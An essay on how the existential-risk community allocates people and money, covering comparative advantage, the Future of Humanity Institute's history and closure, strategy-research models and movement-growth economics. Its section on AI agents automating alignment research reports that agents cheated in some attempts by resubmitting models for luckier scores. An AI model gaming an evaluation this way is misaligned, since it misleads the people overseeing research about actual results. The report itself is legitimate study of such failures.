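80,000 Hours faced this choice early on, when Benjamin Todd and a man called Matt were both considering running it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive and Matt earned to give. Todd writes in *How can we best work together as a community* that the organisation would never have existed if both had earned to give, and that they would have struggled to raise money early on if both had joined it. Matt also gave several other new charities their first funding. The reasoning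 is sound, but the only account of how well it worked comes from someone who took part, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

### What if Dave will not move?

According to 80,000 Hours, comparative advantage is important when three conditions hold. Roles must have diminishing returns or complement each other, the community must respond to a person's choices, and its members' skills must be a poor match for its needs.

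The first condition explains why Carlie and Dave shouldn't both do outreach. With increasing returns and no complementarity, they might do best to take the same role. The third condition makes conflicts between fit and need more common. For example, if a community needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff but 70 per cent of its members are better suited to research, about a fifth of members may have to work in operations despite being better suited to research. Even two people with identical skills would need to take different roles if each role had only one place.

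The second condition is the hardest to check. Suppose Dave already has the only outreach place and will not leave. Carlie would add nothing by joining him, so she should do research and add 2. If she is unsure what he will do, she needs to estimate the chance that he'll switch. The total is 6 if she chooses research. If she chooses outreach, it is 8 if Dave switches to research and 4 if he stays, so outreach is better only if Dave is more likely than not to switch.

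This calculation assumes that Carlie cannot replace Dave. If the outreach post is still open and the employer would choose her over him, she should apply even if he would never do research. She would produce 7 in outreach, whereas the two of them would produce 6 together if she did not apply. Assuming that people do not respond to each other can therefore support opposite advice, depending on whether Dave already has the post.

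In real cases, Ana's choice usually affects a longer chain of people. If she takes the job Ben would have taken, the other job may go to someone she has never met. 80,000 Hours suggests that she ask hiring managers how good the other candidates are and what those candidates would do if rejected. She can also ask how large a donation the organisation would value as much as her labour. When she has little evidence, 80,000 Hours advises starting from the job in which she would have the most impact without coordination, then adjusting. According to a comment on *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, comparative advantage gives very weak career advice once there are more than two goods.

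In a competitive market, wages would mostly match people to the right jobs. Suppose Carlie's wage is 2.5 and Dave's is 0.5, in the same units as their impact, and each employer wants the most impact after wages. An outreach employer would gain 4.5 from Carlie and 3.5 from Dave, so it would hire Carlie. A research employer would lose 0.5 on Carlie and gain 0.5 from Dave, so it would hire Dave. Their choices produce the best assignment, and neither employer needs to know what either person would produce elsewhere. Heckman shows that such wages always exist when each firm hires one worker. Charity salaries do not guide people to jobs in this way, because they are not paid by the people who would benefit from a lower risk of extinction, many of whom are not yet born.

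### Working on someone else's priority

People also disagree about which risks or causes matter most. D_M_x (2018) argues in *Comparative advantage in the talent market* that people should be willing to follow their skills into a cause that is not their first choice. In D_M_x's example, Allison cares most about animal suffering but has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy. Bettina thinks AI matters far more but trained in economics and used to campaign against factory farming.

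Suppose Allison and Bettina would each produce 5 units in the field that suits her skills and 2 in the field she prefers. Each cause gets 2 units if they both work in their preferred fields, and 5 if they swap. Both should welcome the swap, and they don't have to agree on which cause is more important.

But the gain depends on both switching. If Allison switches to AI while Bettina stays there, AI gets 7 units and animals get none, which is worse than before by Allison's own standards. She also risks Bettina changing her mind later. One reader of D_M_x's post pointed out that someone who has spent years building expertise in another cause may not be able to use it in their own. Another worried that people who switched without an explicit exchange would only make popular causes more popular.

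D_M_x suggests that when someone switches causes, a donor could compensate by giving money to the cause they left. This avoids having to find an exact counterpart, but the people involved would still have to agree on how long the donations last and what happens if the donor runs out of money.

The strongest objection is that people may lack motivation and do poor work on a problem they think is secondary. D_M_x thinks people could often learn to care more about it. One reader doubted that this would be enough, having struggled with motivation in public health work despite finding it valuable. The same reader, who was working on biological risk but thought AI was the bigger danger, said that switching is probably easier between two risks to humanity's future than between one of them and animal welfare. Someone who thinks both AI and pandemics could end civilisation loses little by working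 on the second-largest danger, especially if it suits them much better. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Greg Lewis, who was a qualified doctor, which is rare among effective altruist researchers, and saw this as a reason to study biological risks.

Two people who agree about what matters do not need to bargain with each other, and both can follow the general rule. Another reader of the 2018 post noted that the hundredth operations worker in a large community still has value even when ninety-nine others have jobs. Other people's skills matter mainly because they affect how much the next worker would add.

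### From people to organisations

The online reference entry *Comparative advantage*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, applies the idea to groups as well as individuals. Organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have also used the idea to explain their choice of role. In some ways organisations are more like Ricardo's countries than like Carlie and Dave, because they can divide their staff between several activities.

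A prestigious university institute might produce 8 policy briefings or 4 training courses in a year, and a small independent group might produce 3 of either. The institute is better at both. If each divides its time equally between briefings and courses, together they produce 5.5 briefings and 3.5 courses. If the small group only teaches and the institute spends an eighth of its time on teaching, they still produce 3.5 courses but 7 briefings. Total output rises because the institute gives up two briefings for each course it teaches, while the small group gives up only one.

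Prestige helps the institute with briefings because officials are more likely to read them, and an office near the ministry makes meetings easier to arrange. The small group might instead be faster, since it needs no university committee to approve a new course, or freer to criticise a government that funds the institute. Each advantage matters to the choice of specialism only if it helps more with one activity than with another. Having excellent staff who are equally good at everything does not help an organisation decide what to specialise in.

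Some of these advantages also change with use. If the small group accepts a government contract, it may lose the independence that made its criticism credible. Good research can raise an institute's prestige and so make its briefings more effective. A fixed table of outputs leaves out both effects. An organisation that specialises too narrowly may lose the research that made officials listen to it.

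The biggest difference from Ricardo's example is that funders can move money. Ricardo said that if capital and labour could move freely, England's investors and the consumers of both countries would be better off if both the wine and the cloth were made in Portugal. He thought this didn't happen because capital was insecure outside its owner's control and people were reluctant to leave their own country. A foundation doesn't have this reluctance when it moves a grant from one organisation to another.

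If the institute and the small group have equal budgets, a funder could close the small group and double the institute's budget. As long as the institute stayed equally productive, it could run 3.5 courses and still produce 9 briefings, two more than the two organisations produce by specialising. The small group's comparative advantage in teaching therefore does not prove that it should exist. It deserves the money only if the institute would become less productive as it grew, or if the people who run the small group would not work as well elsewhere. Both are common; a good research director, for example, cannot supervise twice as many people equally well.

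The best match between people and organisations may not depend on comparative advantage. Costrell and Loury (2004) note that economists distinguish models in which comparative advantage sorts workers from models in which complementarity does. Suppose a person's output is their ability multiplied by the quality of their institute. Two researchers have abilities of 3 and 1, and two institutes have qualities of 2 and 1. Sending the better researcher to the better institute produces 6 + 1 = 7, and the reverse produces 3 + 2 = 5. Both researchers would be twice as productive at the better institute, so neither has a comparative advantage there. The better researcher should still go there, because doubling a larger output adds more.

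The small group also can't use a price to judge whether the world needs more courses. A merchant in Ricardo's chapter who knows that cloth costs £45 in England and sells for £50 in Portugal can export it profitably without knowing why the prices differ. A non-profit can fill every course and raise all the money it asks for even when courses are no longer scarce, because its donors may not know this either.

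Surveys and conversations with employers can supply some of the missing information, but they go out of date. One reader of D_M_x's post recalled that effective altruists had reported a shortage of web developers, then of AI strategy researchers, then of operations staff. An organisation that rebuilt itself around each shortage would often finish after the shortage had eased, but it would repeat the mistake of West's database experts if it considered only its own strengths. If policy work is badly neglected and good research groups are plentiful, even a group whose comparative advantage is in research may do more good by working on policy.

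## What research institutes produce

A research institute rarely lowers existential risk by itself. It produces papers, ideas and trained people, which reduce the risk only if somebody else, such as a minister or an AI company, acts differently because of them. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied these risks at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024, is an unusually well-documented example. Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), which he warns is neither complete nor unbiased. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff for a more independent history, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough, 2024).

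### From a question to a decision

Researchers first have to turn a vague worry into a question they can answer. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, for example, asked how high the risk of human extinction from natural hazards could be, given the evidence from the distant past. If that risk had been 1 per cent per century, humans would have had about a two-in-a-billion chance of surviving the roughly 2,000 centuries since our species appeared. The natural risk is therefore probably much lower, although the argument needs care because only a species that had survived could make it.

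An institute's work can go wrong from the start if its researchers choose questions for the wrong reasons. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began with a director and three salaried researchers, who sometimes worked on less relevant topics because academic funders would pay for them.

Published results may be wrong, or readers may misunderstand them. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who worked in a programme connected with FHI, estimated that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation. According to Sandberg, people have cited this figure widely and misunderstood it.

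An institute also trains specialists, who can take its methods to other organisations. Training them is hard if few applicants suit the subject. FHI's vacancies were popular, but staff often found the candidates' interests too narrow. In 2018 the institute started a two-year programme in which promising young researchers could learn on the job.

Other people then have to act on the ideas. The estimate of natural extinction risk is useful if it leads a foundation to move money from asteroids to engineered pathogens, but not if everyone who reads it already agreed.

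Changed decisions are the hardest result to confirm. The British prime minister quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* at the United Nations, and a minister spoke favourably of a report on national resilience that FHI had co-written. These speeches show that officials had come across the ideas, but not that the government did anything differently. Knowledge can also reach officials without a famous publication, as when several junior FHI researchers took temporary government posts and advised on technology policy in person.

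### Five types of research

Institutes have to choose which questions to study. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing for Convergence, an organisation that works on existential risk strategy, divide research into five types.

| Type | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | What should we value? | Do future people matter as much as people alive today? |
| Strategy | How can we best achieve our main goal? | How should we divide resources among different existential risks? |
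| Tactics | How should we carry out the plan? | How can the US and Chinese governments build trust over AI? |
| Informing | What is the world like? | How likely is civilisation to recover after a collapse? |
| Improvement | How can we do better research? | How much should moral philosophers rely on intuition? |

Values research supplies a goal for strategy research, which supplies a plan for tactics research. Informing and improvement research support all three. For instance, a funder dividing money among several risks needs to know how likely each one is.

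FHI did some improvement research on very unlikely disasters. Suppose physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their calculation is flawed. If the chance of destruction would be one in 10,000 in that case, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the physicists' figure. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand used this kind of reasoning to criticise earlier studies of accelerator safety.

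### How the value of research changes

Rozendal and colleagues think that the total value of values, strategy or tactics research follows an S-curve as the field matures. Progress is slow at first because people who don't know what they value can't choose good strategic questions, and nobody has yet sorted the subject into clear, separate problems. It speeds up as each good answer suggests new questions and researchers get better at spotting irrelevant ones. It slows again when the remaining questions are very hard, depend on information nobody has, or belong to the level below.

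Suppose that the value of strategy research follows a logistic curve, with x researcher-years producing 100/(1 + e^(−(x − 50)/10)) units of value. The slope of the curve is the marginal value of another researcher-year.

| Researcher-years so far | Total value | Marginal value per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.7 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 95.3 | 0.45 |

Another year of research adds as much value after 20 years as after 80, so a funder who looks only at the next year can't tell a young field from an exhausted one. But another 40 years would add about 68 units in the young field and fewer than 5 in the exhausted one. Funders who compare only marginal values could therefore give up on a young field too soon.

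The authors' rule of thumb is to do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information. They believe people working on existential risk broadly agree on their goal but not on how to achieve it, so they want more strategy research. They would still fund the other types, partly because a moral philosopher, for example, may contribute little to other kinds of work.

In the model, research runs mainly from values down to action. When a reader called Max questioned this, Rozendal agreed that the process goes back and forth and that strategists need a lot of feedback from lower levels. FHI's experience supports Max's point. Its staff worked on technical AI safety for years before making AI governance a key focus, having realised that a technical solution would not help if nobody implemented it.

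Max also doubted that researchers could find many more big strategic insights with this kind of work, though he thought plenty existed. Kristoffersson was more hopeful. Max noted that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable results within a few years. That is a fairer test than most in this area, though people would still have to agree on what counts as valuable.

Strategy research also takes time to produce useful results. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, acting on today's best guess may be better than waiting for a complete plan. The authors acknowledge this but are reluctant to assume so little time remains, because rushed action can do lasting damage.

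The essay argues that strategy research is less likely to cause harm directly, because its advice is general and people have time to correct it before they act. This is only partly reassuring, since a mistaken strategy can misdirect all the work that follows from it. The authors had an interest in the conclusion, as their essay explains why Convergence should exist. Their model is a plausible account of how a field matures, but it gives a funder no way to measure how mature a field is.

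### What came out of FHI

FHI started in 2005 with an initial three years of funding from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur. Nick Bostrom directed it and hired people from several disciplines to study questions that most academics avoided. Their early work was largely about the ethics of human enhancement. They turned towards AI around 2011, after one chapter of a book that Bostrom had begun in 2009 grew into a separate project. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of AI far more intelligent than humans.

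Funding rose after the book's success. According to Sandberg's breakdown, the Oxford Martin School, the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors had given FHI roughly £4 million by 2016. Open Philanthropy granted another £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic.

The number of publications is a poor guide to what this money bought. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. But its few staff felt pressure at the time to write papers that other academics would recognise, and some of the work mainly satisfied the terms of grants. *Superintelligence* took about five years and started as a chapter in another work.

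Campos and Schiff report that AI safety researchers still use concepts that FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) emphasised, such as "corrigibility", roughly an AI system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. FHI staff also ran early surveys of AI experts and helped write an influential 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. During the pandemic, they contributed to a study of government measures against COVID-19, which Sandberg says became one of the ten most widely referenced papers in the journal *Science*'s history.

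FHI also helped start other organisations. Its administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which began in 2012. In 2017 Allan Dafoe set up an AI governance programme at FHI. It became FHI's largest team and left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Jan Leike spent time at FHI and later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's judgements of their answers. Ough reports that every major language model now depends on it.

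FHI doesn't deserve all the credit for this. Leike helped to develop the method after he left, and someone that capable might have done similar work anyway. *Superintelligence* drew on ideas from MIRI as well as FHI, and Sandberg says that associates outside FHI did most of the work to build many of these fields. FHI deserves most credit for paying people to study these subjects when hardly anyone else would. It probably brought the study of existential risk forward by some years, but nobody can say how many or how much safer the world is as a result.

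### Why FHI closed

Former staff mostly blame Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which was FHI's official home. Staff once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. Senior researchers and many junior staff left. Much of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent because of the freeze and the faculty's limited capacity to hire. In late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

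Ough also describes the university's grievances. Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the official email system. They once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, and the faculty had to pay the bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter, he criticised Bostrom for delegating poorly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not invest enough in those relations.

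In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom and investigated him after a racist email he had written in 1996 became public. It later told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom says the university told him that it decided to close FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email played no part in the decision. In its public statement, the university said only that it had reviewed how best to organise its research.

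FHI's closure shows how a host institution can make extra funding useless. If a university decides whom a research team can hire, a larger grant may go unspent even when the team is excellent and has many good ideas. FHI could not accept a donor's offer of money to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project, partly because the project needed outside software engineers and arranging this through the university would have been too difficult.

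Oxford's name was also an asset that staff were reluctant to give up, even when they discussed leaving. They considered joining another department or becoming independent, but none of these plans worked out. Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. The Centre for the Governance of AI left and has thrived, which favours independence, though interest in AI governance was also growing quickly at the time.

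Before making a large grant to a university institute, a funder could ask who controls hiring and whether the money could move with the team. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is more valuable than a large sum.

### Should funders support more research?

One argument against research is that nobody may use the results. Rozendal and colleagues accept that we may already know enough to act, in which case it would be better to lobby influential people or help sensible ones gain influence. Some people go further and argue that policy work is neglected compared with technical research.

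Defenders of research can reply that a finding may take years to become useful. Many of FHI's topics were ridiculed at first and later became respectable. These cases show that patience can be rewarded, but they don't show how often, because people mostly remember the topics that succeeded.

Good researchers are also scarce. FHI hired people on two- or three-year contracts and, by Sandberg's rough estimate, offered extensions to about 30 per cent of them. Doubling an institute's budget would not quickly double its useful work if the best candidates already worked there.

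Some of this scarcity came from Oxford's rules. FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines or anyone without a conventional academic background, and it had to follow the university's pay scale. An independent institute could hire from a wider group. Short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual people, so the 30 per cent figure may partly reflect a willingness to experiment.

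The most serious worry is that research could speed up dangerous technology. MIRI originally aimed to accelerate the development of AI as capable as humans, but changed course in 2005 after recognising the risks. According to Campos and Schiff, its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky later introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. DeepMind might well have found the money elsewhere, as OpenAI might have without its grant from Open Philanthropy.

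Careful researchers can still cause harm when any one of them can act alone. Suppose ten laboratories discover how to make a virus more dangerous, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the method is safe to publish. If they decide independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will publish it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas called this the "unilateralist's curse" and recommended that people in such situations defer to the group or set up institutions to coordinate their decisions.

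FHI researchers also advised other organisations on how to handle dangerous information and promoted differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A funder can apply this principle by supporting vaccine research but not research on making viruses more infectious. This is harder with AI, where a method that makes a system more obedient may also make it more useful and encourage companies to build more powerful versions.

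### Can AI do the research?

AI systems could ease the shortage of researchers by doing some of the work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's false beliefs. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the AI system they used.

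For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small AI model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one specialised processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests and rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. The agents could see each other's results and kept trying new methods until progress stopped, for up to 48 hours.

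The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions of possible improvement achieved on each test. A method that achieved 64 per cent on one test and 36 per cent on another would score 48 per cent. One that achieved 90 per cent and zero would score zero, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing the behaviour on only one test.

The best methods reduced all ten problems. They did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas, and submitted 30 that covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. At the reported rate of about $4 per agent-hour, five agents would cost about $130 over that time, excluding the processors. A researcher paid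 $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for the full eight hours.

But the humans had no chance to see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each problem. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the top one would appear about 5 points better than average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct contest between humans and AI. They also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score.

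Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. But people still chose the problems and the tests, which is much of the work when a danger is new. The agents cannot work this way on a failure that nobody knows how to measure.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a much less defined task. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

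The human experts rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. Their judgement was much worse than their engineering. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few ways to detect a certain kind of change in data, then concluded that no method of that type would work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

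Two papers are a very small sample. The graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, also knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Both studies used the same model, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the model's general ability. The agents did well when a program could score each attempt within an hour or so, and badly when they had to decide whether an idea was worth pursuing. AI has therefore started to relieve the shortage of people who can run experiments and improve known methods. People who can choose good questions and design tests may become more valuable, because each can now direct far more experimental work.

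Strategy research of the kind FHI did cannot be scored automatically. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that on such tasks, AI agents doing the research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, leaving everyone falsely confident that a system is safe. An institute that used AI agents for this work would still need its scarce experts to check the results, and finding the flaw in a persuasive argument can take as long as writing a better one.

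## Movement building compared with direct work

Movement building and direct work compete for the same people and money. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) offers a simple way to compare them. Its main example is effective altruism, which had a few thousand members at the time.

### Awareness and inclination

Cotton-Barratt charts people by awareness, which is how much they know about the movement, and inclination, which is how favourably they view it or would view it if they knew more. Active supporters are high on both. Someone who knows a lot about the movement and dislikes it is a potential opponent.

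People mostly become more aware of a movement over time, and their inclination towards it shifts a little as they learn about it. Supporters speed this up by telling others, while opponents turn some newcomers against the movement. A small movement without opponents may therefore influence policy more than a larger one with vocal opponents.

In this model, publicity means raising the awareness of many people, such as with a stunt that newspapers report widely. Advocacy means improving the inclination of a smaller number, such as with a persuasive opinion piece. This is a narrower sense of "advocacy" than campaigning for new laws. Which helps more depends on how the movement's growth will end, and Cotton-Barratt describes four possibilities.

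| End state | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The movement has enough people to do the work, and supporters drift away as less remains to be done | Fundraising for a specific project |
| Collapse | Opinion turns against the movement, or supporters lose interest and nobody replaces them | Marxism |
| Controversy | Almost everyone knows about the movement, but many people do not support it | Abortion |
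| Acceptance | Almost everyone knows about the movement and agrees with it | Ending the use of lead in consumer products |

Under saturation or acceptance, the movement ends up at roughly the same size whatever its supporters do. They can only speed up its growth, and publicity is usually the faster way. Under controversy, the final size depends on what people think of the movement, so advocacy is probably better. A movement that might collapse should above all avoid creating opponents. Cotton-Barratt thought collapse and controversy were the most likely outcomes for young movements related to effective altruism.

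### What one recruit is worth

If the final size is fixed, extra recruits bring forward all of the movement's later growth. The gain in direct work is

benefit = (final size − current size) × time gained.

Suppose some extra recruits put the movement one day ahead of schedule. Everyone who was going to join later now joins a day earlier and does an extra day of work. Their number is the movement's final size minus its current size. On a graph of membership over time, the benefit is the area between the original curve and the same curve moved one day to the left.

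Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day, and will eventually have 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it a day ahead, so each of the 90,000 people still to join does so a day earlier. This adds 90,000 days of work, or about 250 years, which makes each of the ten recruits worth about 25 years of direct work. A member who could bring in one extra person with a year's effort should clearly do so.

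The answer depends heavily on the final size:

| Final size | Direct work gained per recruit |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.7 years |
| 100,000 | 25 years |
| 10 million | 2,700 years |

Cotton-Barratt rounds the smallest and largest figures to 2.5 and 2,500 years. The value of a recruit differs a thousandfold between the top and bottom rows, and nobody knows how large a young movement will become.

Cotton-Barratt made the same calculation for effective altruism in dollars. He assumed that the movement had 3,000 members who each did $5,000 worth of direct work a year, and that its eventual output would average about $10 billion a year across the possible outcomes. One more member would then be worth about $700,000 of direct work, which he lowered to $300,000 because later work may be less valuable and recruits may already be doing something useful. Most of that value comes from the small chance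 that the movement becomes enormous. If it reached only $250 million a year, his estimate for an unlucky outcome, one more member would be worth about $17,000 before that adjustment. He admitted that he had made up most of the inputs, though he would have been mildly surprised if the results were wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

The formula probably overstates the value of recruitment, even if the estimate of the movement's final size is right. It assumes that ten extra recruits make every later stage of growth happen a day earlier. But if an organiser persuades ten people who were already close to joining, fewer such people remain for the next organiser to persuade. Cotton-Barratt suggests reducing the estimated value of such outreach by up to a factor of ten. The formula also assumes that members cause most of the growth. If a new technology or a political crisis is bringing people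 in, an extra recruit today may hardly change how many join next year.

### Growth that makes enemies

Suppose that a movement with 10,000 members, growing by 10 a day, will eventually reach one million. A controversial stunt would attract 300 new members but put off 1 per cent of everyone who might ever join. That loss would be about 10,000 people at the movement's eventual size. Calculated from its current size, the loss would be only 100, which makes the stunt look very worthwhile.

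The 300 recruits put the movement 30 days ahead. With 990,000 people yet to join, that is a gain of about 81,000 person-years. But the stunt also reduces the final membership by 10,000, which loses 200,000 person-years over the first twenty years at full size. The stunt does more harm than good if people's dislike lasts longer than about eight years after growth has stopped. If it deterred only 0.4 per cent of potential members, the gains and losses over twenty years would roughly balance.

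Small changes in opinion can greatly change how many active supporters a movement has, because those supporters come from the most favourable extreme of opinion. In a population of one billion with normally distributed opinions, a movement that attracts only people at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average can draw on about 72,000 people. Lowering that threshold to 3.7 would add another 35,000, an increase of almost half. A movement might achieve this by explaining itself better. It could also drop its least popular ideas, but Cotton-Barratt warns that it might then lose what made it valuable.

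Direct work can itself improve people's opinion of a movement. Cotton-Barratt thought this was especially true of existential risk, where a lack of credible direct work was holding back interest. He recommended choosing projects that clearly showed what people could do about the problem, even if other projects would reduce the risk more in the short term. That advice suited a field with a few small institutes. AI safety now receives more than a billion dollars a year, so a lack of visible projects is probably a smaller obstacle there, though it may still be one for work on newer or more speculative risks.

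In 2017 Cotton-Barratt added the correction that a larger movement has to spend more effort on communication and coordination, so doubling its size may leave its value well short of double. If total value rises with the square root of membership, one recruit in the example with a final size of 100,000 would be worth about six years of an average member's present output instead of 25.

The correction also covers differences between people. Some would contribute far more than others to a given problem, so the ideal community might include as many of the best-placed people as possible and few others. That could mean a small community for a technical problem and a large one for global poverty, where additional donors still help even when there are already many. But the best-placed people are hard to identify. One senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later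 rated them again. The two who did best had initial ratings of "somewhat above average" and "below average".

### Dividing a movement's money and labour

Cotton-Barratt compares one more recruit with one more worker. In a November 2020 draft, Nuño Sempere asks how a movement should divide all its money and labour from now on. In his model, members can do direct work, recruit others or earn money, and the movement can spend its money on direct work or recruitment, or invest it.

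The movement tries to maximise

V = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) × D^(1−η)/(1−η) dt.

D is the direct work done at time t, and it depends on money and workers. The integral adds up the value of that work over all future time. Later work counts for slightly less, at a rate set by ρ, and η determines how quickly the value of extra direct work falls as more is done in the same year.

Membership, N, changes according to

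dN/dt = b × e^(gt) × R^δ − qN.

The movement gains recruits and loses a fraction q of its members each year. R is recruitment effort, which again combines money and workers. The constant b is the productivity of that effort, g is the rate at which recruiting gets easier, and δ determines how strongly returns diminish. Sempere uses a δ of 0.44 in his examples, so doubling both the recruiters and their budget brings in only about 36 per cent more recruits.

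When η is 1.1, the number of recruiters under the best plan eventually grows by about 3.0 per cent a year, and the number of direct workers by about 2.1 per cent. Although the number of direct workers keeps growing, their share of the two groups tends to zero. Sempere compares this to a Ponzi scheme, because in the distant future nearly everyone is either recruiting or earning money.

Recruitment and direct work grow at different rates because their growth has different causes. Recruitment grows faster if wages rise quickly or recruiting gets easier. Growth in direct work depends mainly on investment returns, patience and how quickly extra work in the same year loses value. If even a tiny gap between the rates is permanent, the slower-growing group eventually makes up almost none of the total.

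Direct workers' share can take a very long time to shrink. If the two groups started at the same size and grew at these long-run rates, direct workers would still make up 30 per cent of the combined total after a century. With η at 0.9, Sempere's other example, the growth rates differ by only 0.02 percentage points a year, and direct workers would still make up 45 per cent after a thousand years.

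A small change in η would also reverse the result. If η were 0.89 instead of 0.9, direct workers would grow faster than recruiters under the same equations, but Sempere's solution would no longer apply because the share of members in direct work cannot exceed 100 per cent. In a later version of the model, total membership and the shares of members in direct work and recruitment settle at constant levels under plausible assumptions. Almost all the spending eventually goes to one of the two activities, but it could be either.

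Sempere's simulations show little of this pattern in the near term. Almost everyone starts by earning money, because investments grow faster than wages, and membership falls slightly before rising. The simulated movement starts with $10 billion, but Sempere gives its initial membership as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in others, so it has either $1 million or $100,000 per member. This inconsistency makes the early years of the simulation hard to apply to a real movement.

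An infinite horizon favours recruitment because recruits always have more time to make up for the effort of recruiting them. Suppose that in one year a member can either do one unit of direct work or recruit a fifth of a person, and that each full recruit does one unit a year. Recruiting is better if more than five years remain afterwards. A movement with a known end date should therefore recruit until about five years before it and then switch entirely to direct work. Without an end date, one more year of recruiting always looks better, but a movement that reasoned this way every year would never do any direct work. Sempere avoids this paradox by assuming that recruitment has strongly diminishing returns.

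Existential risk makes a very long horizon hard to justify, since a catastrophe could end the movement. Sempere left such risks out but noted that they might call for less patience. For example, people who expect transformative AI within a few years have less reason to recruit anyone who needs long training.

### How many people work on these risks

McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff worked on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. He listed organisations he found through online searches and estimated how many staff at each worked on AI safety. His fitted curve for technical staff rises by 21 per cent a year.

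The total is rough. Readers pointed out that it omits academics who study AI safety outside AI safety organisations, along with many Chinese institutes. It also overcounts some broad research centres, where perhaps a quarter of staff work on catastrophic risks. The non-profit Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Some of the apparent increase since 2022 may come from a more complete list.

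Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staffing at AI companies and suggested that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. The two estimates cover different groups, but both describe a small field. Comparable figures for biosecurity are hard to find, and any total would depend on whether it included the many people who study ordinary infectious disease.

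The field grew by about 230 people a year between 2022 and 2025. If it eventually has 10,000 people, one recruit is worth roughly 38 years of direct work under Cotton-Barratt's formula, or about four years after the tenfold reduction for outreach that reaches only people already close to joining. If the field stops growing at 2,000, one recruit is worth about four years of direct work, or about five months after the same reduction.

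Even these reduced figures may be too high, because outside events probably caused much of the growth. Non-technical work began to expand faster around 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and funding has risen sharply since. Many who joined might have done so without organised recruitment.

### Results from training programmes

Training programmes provide the most direct evidence about recruitment. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 18 of the course's 342 participants were already working on AI safety when it began. By early 2024, 123 were doing so more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

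BlueDot does not claim to have caused all 105 career changes. According to their applications, 85 of these people already wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot's staff judged that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

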